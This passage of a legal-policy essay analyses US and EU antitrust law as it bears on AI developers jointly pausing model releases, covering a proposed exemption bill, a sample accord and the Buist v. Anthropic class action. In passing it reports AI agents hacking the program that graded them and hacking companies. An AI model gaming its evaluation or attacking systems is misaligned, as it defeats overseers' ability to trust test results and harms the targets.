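5. improve AI autonomously, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the outcomes above
6. be vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or that benefits one of the four countries

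The list is broad on the risks that most worry safety researchers. Item 4, which requires no further damage, probably covers the attempt by OpenAI's agents to hack the program that graded them. Item 5 covers the self-improvement that prompted Anthropic's June essay, but only when it threatens one of the other harms. The list omits fraud, bad medical advice and harm to children, so developers who agreed to hold back a model for those reasons would have no exemption.

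### Separate rules for information and delay

Companies may exchange information or assistance about a covered risk without notifying anyone, if they act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with that risk. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so one developer could lend another its test equipment. A company that receives help must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses.

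Companies may also agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI, again solely to reduce covered risks. Limits on testing can serve that purpose because tests can themselves cause harm. Schnabel and Crane recall that the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test.

Before a delay, the companies must send written notice to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they do not have to wait for a reply. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay and does not require them to show that a milder measure would have failed. Felstead had proposed a stricter approach: amending the joint-venture statute to permit output restrictions only through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

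The bill is meant to protect developers from state antitrust claims, but its exemption may not cover all state antitrust law. The bill takes its definition of "antitrust laws" from the 2015 cybersecurity statute, which includes state antitrust law only so far as it is consistent with federal law. The sponsors added that such laws are consistent "to the extent they do not conflict". A plaintiff could argue that a state rule stricter than the federal one does conflict, and that the exemption therefore does not apply to it.

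### Proving that commercial motives were insubstantial

The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a developer relying on it would have to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose the bill requires. Despite the word "exclusive", the bill allows other purposes if they account for "not more than an insubstantial part" of the action, but it does not define "insubstantial".

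Almost every joint delay has some commercial appeal. A developer whose model has failed a test will be relieved that its rivals can't launch either. A court could treat that relief as incidental and look for the developer's reason for signing, but a jury that reads the company's emails may not separate the two. Plaintiffs would quote Dario Amodei's remark that coordination would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

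The most useful evidence would date from before the dispute. A developer could produce a written rule it adopted before anyone knew whose model would fail, results from an independent evaluator, and minutes showing that safety staff made the decision without the sales department. Evidence that the developer had once held back a model under the same rule, even though doing so cost it money, would help even more.

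This makes the defence easier for some signatories than for others. Under the sample accord, the developer whose model passed the test gives up two months of sales, so its claim to have acted for safety is believable. The same claim is harder to believe from the developer whose model failed, because the accord protects it from competition. Each company has to prove its own purpose, so the first developer's defence could succeed and the second's fail. US antitrust law makes each conspirator liable for three times the customers' entire loss, and the second developer might then have to pay all of it alone.

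The defence would also not end most lawsuits early. Judges can rarely dismiss a case at the outset when the defence depends on the defendant's motives, so plaintiffs would first collect documents and question executives under oath. The bill would improve a developer's chances of winning, but it would rarely spare the developer years of litigation, which are much of what company lawyers fear. Congress could reduce the problem by presuming a proper purpose whenever an independent evaluator, rather than the developers, had triggered the delay.

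### The incomplete ban on price-fixing

The bill states that its information clause does not permit price-fixing, market allocation, monopolization, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information, but this statement does not mention the delay clause. Senator Jim Banks's office (2026) did not distinguish between the clauses in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, which described the bill as explicitly prohibiting such conduct. The one-page summary of the Act from Senator Adam Schiff's office similarly lists price-fixing and market allocation under "What Stays Illegal".

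The omission may be deliberate, because a joint refusal to release a model could count as a boycott, and a ban on boycotts might then cancel the permission to delay. This reason does not explain why the ban on price-fixing and market allocation also does not apply to the delay clause.

The gap would matter because the delay clause covers agreements that "otherwise" limit the use or deployment of AI. Suppose three developers agree to charge at least $10,000 a month for a model with strong hacking skills, so that few criminals can afford it. Or suppose one agrees to sell such a model only to banks and another only to power companies, so that each can vet its customers. Both arrangements limit use and have a security rationale. The developers would still have to prove their exclusive purpose, and would probably fail in most cases, but nothing in the text stops them from trying. The sponsors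 could fix this by extending the ban on price-fixing and market allocation to the delay clause, while leaving out boycotts.

### Secret notices and the injunction power

The Justice Department would have to keep the notices secret, with no discretion to release them under freedom-of-information law. Some secrecy is justified, because a notice might describe a weakness that attackers could exploit or reveal an unreleased model. But customers, smaller rivals and state attorneys general would not learn that the developers had agreed to withhold a product. The bill preserves the right to sue over conduct outside the exemption, but that right is of little use to people who don't know the conduct occurred. A short public statement of the delay, its expected length and the kind of risk that prompted it would reveal little to an attacker.

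Another drawback of the confidentiality clause is that the Department may use the notices "solely" for the bill's section on injunctions. Read literally, this limit would stop antitrust officials from passing a warning about attacks on power grids to the agency that protects the grids. The sponsors are very unlikely to have intended this.

Under the injunction section, the Attorney General may ask a court to stop conduct that violates the antitrust laws. The exemption would not block the injunction if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the Attorney General showed that their actions were reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall. The second ground would be useful to an administration opposed to pauses, which could argue that an American pause lets China catch up. Chinese development of threatening AI is itself a covered risk. Once the companies have proved their purpose,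 harm to customers is not a ground for an injunction, even if the harm is large and the gain in safety is small.

### Clause 3 of the sample accord under the bill

In the earlier example, the first developer's model can help with an attack on a power grid, a risk that clearly falls within the list. The three developers would send a notice naming the risk, the models affected and the 60-day period, and could begin the hold the same day.

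But the developers would have signed the accord months earlier, before anyone knew what would go wrong. A notice sent at signing could hardly describe a "specific" risk, but one sent only after the failed test might come too late, because a plaintiff could argue that the coordination began at signing. Cautious developers would send a general notice at signing and a specific one after each failure.

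The second developer's model passed the test, so whether the exemption covers delaying it depends on which reason for the delay the court accepts. The delay qualifies if the reason is that the test may have missed the same capability in that model. The other reason is that the delay removes the motive to test less rigorously. That may also improve safety, but it works by protecting the developer whose model failed from competition, which the plaintiff would describe as a commercial purpose.

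Clause 3 also applies to any failed test, even one unrelated to the six risks. A plaintiff could also object to the fixed 60-day period and to the lack of an independent judge of which models are comparable. The bill would probably protect the accord under US law if the accord limited the hold to covered risks, let an independent evaluator decide which models are comparable, and ended the hold once the danger was under control. The bill would not bind EU, UK or Chinese authorities.

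### The pandemic exemption as an alternative model

Congress took a different approach in the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006, which gives a limited antitrust exemption to companies that work together on countermeasures, such as vaccines and treatments, against epidemics and biological attacks. The Secretary of Health and Human Services convenes the companies, chairs the meetings and keeps a full transcript. Taking part in the meetings does not violate antitrust law, but any agreement the companies reach there needs separate approval.

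The Secretary sends the written agreement to the Attorney General, who consults the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and normally has 15 business days to decide. The Attorney General may approve it only after finding that it will have no substantial anticompetitive effect beyond what is reasonably necessary to make the product available. An approval comes up for renewal after three years.

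Drug companies use such agreements to increase supply, so the statute is not a precedent for withholding a product. But a cautious lawyer would prefer its procedure to that of the Schiff-Banks bill. Once the Attorney General has approved an agreement, companies that follow it are exempt, and no jury has to judge their motives. If AI developers could submit a standing accord for the same approval, they would wait about three weeks once and could then act immediately on each failed test. The public would also have an official finding that the restriction was necessary.

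Prior approval, like the Defense Production Act, would require a willing government. Under the Schiff-Banks bill, developers could pause despite the administration's objections if they could later defend the pause in court. Someone who trusts the developers more than the administration will prefer the bill to prior approval, which guards better against a cartel. For an agreement as restrictive as clause 3, prior approval seems the better choice. The exchange of urgent warnings does not need prior approval, and even a three-week wait would be too long.

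### Progress in Congress

The proposal has broadened since the Law Reform Institute drafted it. The Institute's May 2025 version, which Felstead quotes, protected only the exchange of information and assistance. On 18 June 2026 Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, offered a longer version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which allowed companies to exchange information to coordinate delays. Five weeks later the Schiff-Banks bill expressly allowed them to "enter into agreements" to delay.

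Latta's amendment also gave the agencies more power. Companies had to notify the FTC as well as the Justice Department, and they lost their protection if either agency determined that they were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Company lawyers would have had little confidence in an exemption that either agency could end on its own determination. The July bill made the protection firmer by requiring proof in court, but it dropped the only general safeguard for competition.

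Latta and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced the July bill in the House on the same day that the senators introduced it in the Senate. Five Republicans and two Democrats joined them, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). Google is the only frontier developer on the office's list of endorsers, which includes the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the America First Policy Institute. Gail Slater, a former head of the Antitrust Division, also praised the bill for minimising the competition risk of information sharing between rivals. None of the supporters the senators quoted mentioned joint delays. The coalition is broad, but it formed around foreign theft and shared warnings, and some members might leave if the debate turned to pausing.

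The sponsors have also tried to add an exemption to the annual defence policy bill, which Congress has to pass. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year, but that it apparently did not survive negotiations. By mid-October the bill had passed the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A final version could still include the exemption.

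The separate bills have made little visible progress. Both went to the judiciary committees in July (PolicySoup, 2026, *S. 5105 (119th)* and *H.R. 9914 (119th)*), and in early December there is no sign that either committee has voted. Both bills will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. The cybersecurity statute on which they rely is itself in force only under a stopgap that expires on 11 December, and its supporters hope to renew it through the same defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

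## The case against joint restraint, and for rules made by government

Critics of the exemption will be content if the bills lapse in January. They think the leading developers should not decide among themselves when to slow down, however carefully Congress words the permission. But they disagree about what should happen instead. The Trump administration distrusts both the exemption and the new regulations the companies want. Other critics take the danger from AI seriously and want governments to impose the restraint.

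### Whether the companies mean it

FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson gave the first public sign of the administration's view on 15 September 2026, three days after Dario Amodei asked for a waiver. Ferguson said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask Washington for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption" at the same time. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reported that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Three weeks later, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the exemption request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

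The suspicion is reasonable, but the companies' behaviour also has an innocent explanation. A developer that believed the danger was real would want a law and, until there was one, permission to coordinate. Constantin reported that Anthropic's plan also gives outside evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. This scrutiny would be awkward for a cartel, although evaluators looking for dangerous capabilities might not notice that a delay also kept prices up.

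Motives may be mixed. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays pleased both Baptists, who disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers, who had Sunday customers to themselves. A developer can likewise support a pause both on principle and because it stands to gain. The potential gain is a reason to examine the pause's effects closely, but it doesn't show that the pause is a bad idea.

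### How a pause could protect the leaders

The administration's charge of "moat-digging", which Law360 reported, is about those effects. At Georgetown, Ferguson described the worry that the companies want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge".

A pause alone does little to protect the companies that agree to it from competitors. If three leading developers stop for 60 days, a fourth that never signed gains 60 days on them. Ordinary cartels often fail in a similar way, because their high prices attract newcomers. Regulation can remove this threat by making it more expensive to enter the market. Suppose a new law required every advanced model to pass a test that costs $20 million. A company with billions in revenue could easily afford it, but a start-up with $40 million would have to spend half its money. The leaders could then agree to slow down with little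 fear that a newcomer would overtake them.

Ferguson therefore has a good objection to combining an exemption with regulation. The objection is weaker against an exemption without regulation, or against regulation that applies only to the few most capable models.

A pause can also protect the leading developers from each other, as clause 3 of the sample accord protects the developer whose model failed. Even when no newcomer is involved, a pause makes the leaders more likely to keep their current ranking.

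Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, said in June that "mega-powerful companies" were entrenching their influence through AI, according to MLex (2026). In September she warned of the high concentration of economic power and called for European regulation to spot problems quickly, as laSexta reported in *Teresa Ribera defiende regular la inteligencia artificial en la UE* (2026). *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that American and European regulators are also investigating the risk that a few companies will monopolise key parts of the AI industry. These concerns are broader than safety agreements, but an authority that already suspects the leading developers of entrenching themselves will demand strong proof that their joint delay serves another purpose.

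### Private decisions about public danger

Critics argue that even honest developers with no wish to exclude anyone would be making decisions that belong to the public. Under clause 3, three companies decide how much danger is acceptable and how long everyone else must wait for a product. The people who bear the risk cannot vote the companies out, and customers have no right to an explanation or an appeal. Amodei's September proposal is open to this objection because, in Constantin's account, governments would need to permit the talks but not take part in them.

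American courts have long shared this unease. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers organised a boycott of shops that sold copies of their designs, and ran a private tribunal to enforce it. The Supreme Court objected, among other things, that the Guild had made itself an "extra-governmental agency". It did not accept that the designers' grievance, though genuine, entitled them to police an industry.

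Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, agrees with the developers that there is a collective-action problem, but agrees with the critics on the solution. In a talk quoted in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*, he said the only way around the problem is democracy, with common rules that apply to every company.

The developers could reduce the problem by letting an independent evaluator make the decisions and by publishing them. But the developers would still choose the evaluator and write its instructions.

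### Whether competition makes AI safer

On 17 September Ribera went further and said that competition between AI companies mitigates risk, according to Law360. If she is right, a joint pause could make AI more dangerous even if the companies meant to make it safer. But Ribera did not want to rely on competition alone. In a New York speech that day, she said that traditional enforcement had sometimes come too late in digital markets and that "we need ex-ante rules" (rules that bind companies in advance), according to an extract published by the European Commission.

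Two of her colleagues see competition differently. The day before, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had called on Europe to "pace the frontier", as Soares and Jahangir reported in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (2026). In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital technology, said that relentless competition was pushing AI companies to relax their efforts to keep control of their systems, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Η ΕΕ εκφράζει ανησυχία για έναν αγώνα δρόμου στον τομέα της ΤΝ* (2026).

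Ribera and Virkkunen could both be right about different dangers. A bank that finds its AI agent leaking customer data will switch to a more careful supplier, so developers have a commercial reason to prevent leaks. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a power grid, most of the victims never bought the model and can't respond by switching suppliers, so competition gives developers much less reason to prevent such attacks.

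Independent developers also try different safety methods, and one may find a fault that another missed. Three companies that adopt a single protocol will share its blind spots. This argument is stronger against a shared test that replaces each developer's own tests than against a shared minimum, and it hardly applies to a short pause after a failed test.

### A legal duty in place of an agreement

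A government could write the sample accord into law, requiring that incident reports go to a public agency and that each hold last until the failed model met the standard. The three developers might behave just as they would under the accord, but they would be obeying the law rather than keeping promises to rivals.

US antitrust law treats restraints imposed by government differently from those agreed between competitors. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), landlords argued that a rent-control ordinance amounted to price-fixing because it capped what all of them could charge. The Supreme Court held that there was no agreement, because the city had imposed the cap on its own authority. The same reasoning would protect developers that all delayed their models because a statute required them to.

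A statute would also solve the developers' original problem better than a contract could. Each developer would know that all its rivals had to wait, including those that would never have signed the accord. A statute would answer much of the complaint about accountability too, because a legislature can hear from customers and smaller rivals before it acts, and courts can review what the agency does.

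Government rules could still entrench large companies, because those companies lobby, and they can do so together. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that railways had not broken the Sherman Act by campaigning jointly for laws that would hurt truckers, whatever their motives. Developers can therefore jointly ask Congress for a mandatory pause, but pausing together to make Congress act would be legally risky. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), court-appointed lawyers in Washington, D.C., had refused new cases until the city raised their fees, and the Court held their boycott per se illegal.

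### Why official encouragement is not enough

Officials often intervene without imposing a legal duty, and companies that mistake encouragement for permission can be convicted. The leading American case is *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940). During the Depression, small refiners were selling surplus gasoline so cheaply that prices fell across the Midwest. The major oil companies agreed that each would choose one or more small refiners, called its "dancing partners", and buy their surplus. Prices rose, and the Justice Department prosecuted the companies.

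The companies said that federal officials had known about the buying and approved of it. A 1933 statute had allowed industries to obtain antitrust immunity through codes that the President approved, but the companies had no such approval for this programme. The Supreme Court held that it made no difference if officials had "winked at" the buying, because companies could obtain immunity only in the way Congress had specified.

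The ruling fits AI closely because Congress has again laid down a procedure. A President who wanted developers to pause together could sponsor a voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, with the findings and supervision it requires. An approving remark at a White House meeting would not replace those steps. It might persuade the Justice Department not to prosecute, and it would help executives facing criminal charges argue that they had acted in good faith. But customers could still sue, as they have in *Buist v. Anthropic* over an alleged slowdown agreement (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, 2026).

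Encouragement from state officials gives developers no more protection from antitrust law than encouragement from federal officials. On 3 September, five state legislators responded to reports of AI agents hacking companies with a press release, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026). A state can shield anticompetitive conduct from federal antitrust law, but under *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980) it must clearly express a policy of doing so and actively supervise the companies, and a press release does neither.

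EU law makes a similar distinction. In *Commission and France v Ladbroke Racing* (1997), a British bookmaker challenged the French system that gave a single body the exclusive right to take pooled bets away from the racecourse. The Court of Justice held that the competition rules cover only what companies do on their own initiative. The rules do not apply if national law requires the anticompetitive conduct or leaves no room for competition. They do apply if the law leaves some room for competition and the companies agree not to compete.

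Government pressure can count as compulsion without a statute, but only if it is extreme. In *Asia Motor France v Commission* (1996), the EU's lower court required objective and consistent evidence of "irresistible" pressure, such as a threat of measures that would cause the companies heavy losses. Lesser pressure may do no more than reduce the fine. French farmers and slaughterers agreed on minimum beef prices during the mad cow crisis of 2001, after the agriculture minister had pushed for a deal. The Commission fined their federations but treated the minister's role as a mitigating factor.

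A member state that wants a pause should therefore impose it directly rather than order developers to agree on one. In *Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (2003), the Court of Justice held that Italy's competition authority had to disregard a law that had pushed match manufacturers into a cartel. The authority could not punish the manufacturers for past conduct that the law had required, but the law would not protect them in future.

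Permission from a foreign government gives even less protection. In the *Wood Pulp* case (1988), American exporters relied on a US statute that exempted export cartels. The Court of Justice saw no conflict with EU law, because the statute allowed such cartels without requiring them. The Schiff-Banks bill would likewise allow joint delays without requiring them, so it would give developers no defence under EU law.

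### The 30-day review and Amodei's November plan

The American executive order on pre-release review does not protect agreements between developers from competition law, because it leaves each developer free to refuse. If three developers promise one another to give the government 30 days with each new model, they are responsible for that agreement. If Congress made the 30 days compulsory and the developers agreed to wait 90, the statute would cover the first 30 days, and the developers would have to justify the other 60.

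The review may not be truly voluntary. By May the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described a series of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. A company under such pressure may feel it has no choice. Yet unwritten pressure is hard to prove in court, and pressure on each company to accept a review would not excuse an agreement between companies about launch dates.

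Von der Leyen's plan raises the same difficulty in Europe. She wants to bring AI developers together to discuss how public authorities can help them pace frontier development, as Stanciuc reported in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (2026). If the developers agreed on a timetable at such a meeting, Article 101 would apply to their agreement. The Commission's presence would make the meeting look less like a conspiracy, but an invitation to talk would not compel any developer to delay a model.

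Amodei's November proposals are different because they would create duties. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

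The mandatory wait would avoid most of the legal problems with clause 3. A developer's own new model would trigger the wait, so no developer would need to know what its rivals were training or whether their models had failed a test, and no one would have to decide which rival models were comparable. Because each developer would wait without agreeing to anything, the rules against anticompetitive agreements would not apply in Europe or China either. The law would not protect developers that agreed to start waiting before it took effect, or that privately agreed on a generous reading of "much stronger".

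David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to an Axios report in December. The charge seems weaker against the required wait than against some of the other proposals, because only a developer with a much stronger model has to wait, and that will usually be one of the leaders. Outside tests and resident evaluators cost money whatever a company's size, so Congress would need to exempt smaller developers. The power to block training is a bigger worry, since a government that intervenes case by case could use it to punish a company it disliked.

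### Slow legislation and foreign rivals

Supporters of joint restraint reply that the law will come too late. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, with most of its duties taking effect later. Amodei said in September that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet within as little as six months, as Godoy reported. If that is even roughly right, developers need some way to coordinate before a legislature can act.

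This is a serious objection to waiting for Congress, though the exemption also requires Congress to act. A short statute that only permits cooperation may pass sooner than one that creates a testing regime and an agency to run it, but neither has passed so far. An administration that suspects the companies of trying to keep out competitors is unlikely to push for either. Hanley and Rao accept that good rules may have to wait for "real leadership" in Washington, and suggest a structure for safety talks in the meantime.

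The other reply is that a national law leaves foreign developers free to carry on, but so does a pact among three American companies. US officials and some technology executives already argue that slowing down could give China an advantage, according to Soares and Jahangir. Neither a statute nor a pact can stop a foreign company from training a model in its own country, but a statute can keep a foreign model that failed the test off the domestic market, which a private pact cannot do. A private agreement could in principle include a Chinese developer without waiting for a treaty, but it would then have to satisfy Chinese law as well.

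## Is a joint pause a cartel under US law?

Congress has neither exempted joint pauses nor made a pause compulsory, so section 1 of the Sherman Act governs any joint pause that affects American customers. A plaintiff must first prove that the developers made an agreement. If it is of a type that courts condemn per se, the developers lose without a chance to justify it. Their executives also risk criminal prosecution, which the Justice Department in practice reserves for agreements of that type. Courts assess any other agreement under the rule of reason, but they may still refuse to count safety in the developers' favour.

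Developers who signed the sample accord could hardly deny having agreed. *Buist v. Anthropic*, the September 2026 consumer class action, is harder to judge because the four companies are not known to have signed anything.

### When similar decisions amount to an agreement

Suppose a new study shows that frontier models can help amateurs make a dangerous virus, and three developers postpone their launches that week. They have acted alike, but each may have had its own reasons. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), the Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour does not by itself prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), it added that plaintiffs must set out facts that make an agreement plausible, or the judge will dismiss the case before they can demand documents.

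Lawyers call such facts "plus factors". One of the strongest is conduct that would make no sense for a company acting alone, and the developers' own case for coordination suggests that a solo pause fits that description. Anthropic has written that a pause by one lab would mainly change who leads. If a developer pauses anyway, a court could infer that it knew its rivals would join in. The developer could reply that it feared the danger, or the lawsuits that would follow an accident. That is believable if its own model has misbehaved, but less so if only a rival's has.

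A court can find a conspiracy even if the companies never negotiated with each other. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, listing all eight as recipients, and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on cheaper cinemas. There was no direct evidence that the distributors had discussed it with each other. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy because each distributor knew that the others had received the same invitation, and each took part in a plan that needed all of them to work. An essay that asks the whole AI industry to slow down is somewhat similar, because each developer that reads it knows the others have been asked too.

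Companies can also coordinate in public. In 1990 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled in a case against oil companies that had publicly announced changes in the prices they charged petrol stations. Drivers had little use for the information, and the court held that a jury could infer that the announcements were meant for rivals. Airline passengers later sued, alleging that executives' public praise of "capacity discipline" was code for an agreement to fly fewer seats. A judge let the case proceed in 2016, and American and Southwest later paid a combined $60 million to settle.

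Public statements about the pace of AI have a much wider audience than announcements of wholesale petrol prices. Legislators, employees and voters have reasons to care what Dario Amodei thinks about the danger, so a judge would hesitate to treat an essay as a coded message to rivals. A statement such as "we will pause if you do" is riskier because it is worded as an offer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against an offer even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 it obtained an order against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used an earnings call to propose a truce with its only rival. Private plaintiffs cannot sue over an unaccepted offer, and the FTC's usual remedy is an order not to repeat the conduct.

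A one-sided promise can become an agreement, as OpenAI's charter shows. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-minded rival and start helping it. Felstead points out that a company can stop competing on its own, but can hardly help a rival without the rival's consent. The charter says that OpenAI would settle the details in "case-by-case agreements". Until OpenAI makes such an agreement, section 1 probably doesn't apply to the promise.

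A pause that relies on hints would avoid some of this legal risk, but it would not assure any developer that the others will wait. Commitments, notices, verification and penalties would provide that assurance, but as Felstead observes, they would also prove to a court that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

### Asking the government for a slowdown

Rivals may lobby together, even for rules that restrict competition. Lawyers call this protection the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after the 1961 railway case and *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965). In *Pennington*, large coal companies and a union had pressed the Secretary of Labor for a minimum wage that small mines could not afford. The Supreme Court held that joint efforts to influence officials do not break the Sherman Act, even if the companies want to eliminate competitors. The main exception is for shams, such as baseless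 objections that a company files only to delay a rival's permit.

The Noerr-Pennington doctrine covers harm that results from a government decision, but not harm that companies cause themselves while they wait for one. That is why the Washington, D.C. lawyers who stopped taking cases to win higher fees lost in 1990.

In July 2026 employees of several developers signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development. The statement is almost certainly lawful. Amodei's September essay is a harder case because it addresses both the government and developers. Its request for a waiver is ordinary lobbying, but it also calls on developers to limit the rate of progress. They could do that without any official decision, so a judge would probably consider that call separately.

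Lawful lobbying can still be used against a company at trial. A footnote in *Pennington* lets judges admit evidence of protected lobbying if it helps to show the purpose of other conduct. The July statement could not itself be the offence, but a jury might hear that its signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Plaintiffs would offer that as proof that no company would have slowed down alone.

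### *Buist v. Anthropic*

The four plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that their complaint has one count, under section 1, and asks for triple damages and an injunction.

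The plaintiffs describe a deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The proposal was Amodei's essay of 12 September. Elon Musk reposted it within about an hour, writing "Dario is right". Sam Altman endorsed the call and promised that OpenAI would take the plan's first step. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the essay the right path and linked it to an industry standards body he had proposed in the summer. The plaintiffs also allege that a working group of company representatives has met regularly since July. Stan notes that the plaintiffs have no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

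These statements are good evidence that four executives shared an opinion, but weaker evidence that four companies made a commitment. It is hard to say what SpaceXAI promised when Musk wrote "Dario is right". The step Altman accepted, letting independent evaluators work inside OpenAI, does not limit what the company can release. None of the quoted statements specifies a model, a date or a maximum speed. Altman's remark two days later that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" comes closer to the alleged agreement, but he could hold that view about the industry without having made a deal.

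The working group is the more promising part of the plaintiffs' case, because courts are used to inferring an agreement when rivals meet privately and then change their behaviour in similar ways. But the plaintiffs do not know what the group discussed. To find out, they need the companies' documents, which they can get only after persuading the judge that an agreement is plausible.

The plaintiffs' theory of harm is unusual because no price has risen. Subscribers pay for today's model and for future improvements, so they get less for their money if improvements slow and the monthly price stays the same. The plaintiffs call this lost value a "quality-adjusted overcharge". The idea is sound economics, but by Levine's account the plaintiffs concede that the slowdown had not yet affected any product when they sued. This weakens their claim for damages more than their claim for an injunction,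 because a threatened loss is enough for an injunction.

The plaintiffs object to the companies' collective restraint, which they call a "shortcut," according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They do not object to a company deciding by itself to slow down for safety, or to the companies lobbying for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Because they do not challenge the lobbying, it is harder for the companies to win on Noerr-Pennington alone. A jury would also hear both sides claim to be protecting the public, since the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies govern its safety.

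The companies' best defence is probably that they never agreed to limit anything. They can also argue that nobody has yet suffered a loss, and that the essay and its replies were political speech. Some may try to force subscribers into individual arbitration, which OpenAI's consumer terms have long required for most disputes. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reported that a federal judge in California refused to send a similar group of users to arbitration, but dismissed their antitrust claim. But Microsoft had not sold those users their ChatGPT subscriptions, so OpenAI has a stronger argument for arbitration than Microsoft had.

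OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the other companies' a day later. Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins is due to hold the first case conference on 23 December. The court does not appear to have ruled yet on whether the alleged agreement existed or was illegal, and it has not certified a class.

### What a pause could cost in damages

Suppose 10 million subscribers each pay $20 a month for an AI service, and a joint pause makes the service worth 10% less for two months than it would have been with competition. Over those two months, the subscribers pay $400 million and lose $40 million in value. The court would triple the loss to $120 million in damages, or $12 for each subscriber. Nobody would sue alone for $12, so the claim is practical only as a class action.

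The 10% is the hardest figure to prove. An economist would have to estimate how much better the models would have become without the pause and what that improvement would have been worth to an ordinary subscriber. The companies would reply that some subscribers gained from a safer product or would not have noticed the difference. If the pause lasted a year, the same assumptions would produce $720 million. Businesses that buy access to the models in bulk could also bring larger claims of their own.

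Companies of this size can afford $120 million. An injunction could matter more, especially if the judge worded it so broadly that the developers' lawyers stopped them from discussing joint tests as well as joint delays.

### Output restriction or useful collaboration

Once a plaintiff has proved an agreement, the judge has to decide what kind it is. The best authority for each side is *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The NCAA, which runs American college sport, had limited how many football games could be televised. The Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn output limits between competitors per se, but it applied the rule of reason because rival teams cannot sell a football season unless they agree on the rules of the game. The NCAA still lost because its plan had reduced the number of televised games and raised their price, and the teams did not need the plan to play.

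Judges also hesitate to apply the per se rule to a type of agreement they have little experience with. Felstead suggests that *NCAA* allows this, but the Court expressly said in that case that lack of experience was not its reason for avoiding the rule. In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), the Court applied the rule to doctors who had agreed on maximum fees, even though courts had seen few antitrust cases about medicine. Developers would therefore have to show that their type of agreement is new, not just that AI is. A pause that depends on a test result might qualify, but a simple promise by three companies to release nothing until spring would not.

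*Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979) offers developers a better argument. Thousands of composers had pooled their songs so that a broadcaster could buy one licence for all of them at a single price. This was literally price fixing, but the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because the blanket licence was in effect a new product that no composer could sell alone, and a single licence needs a single price. Developers could argue that they too are creating something no company can supply alone, a test result that outsiders can compare and trust. This argument fits a joint testing programme better than a joint pause, because it is harder to argue that customers receive a new product when two companies withhold their models.

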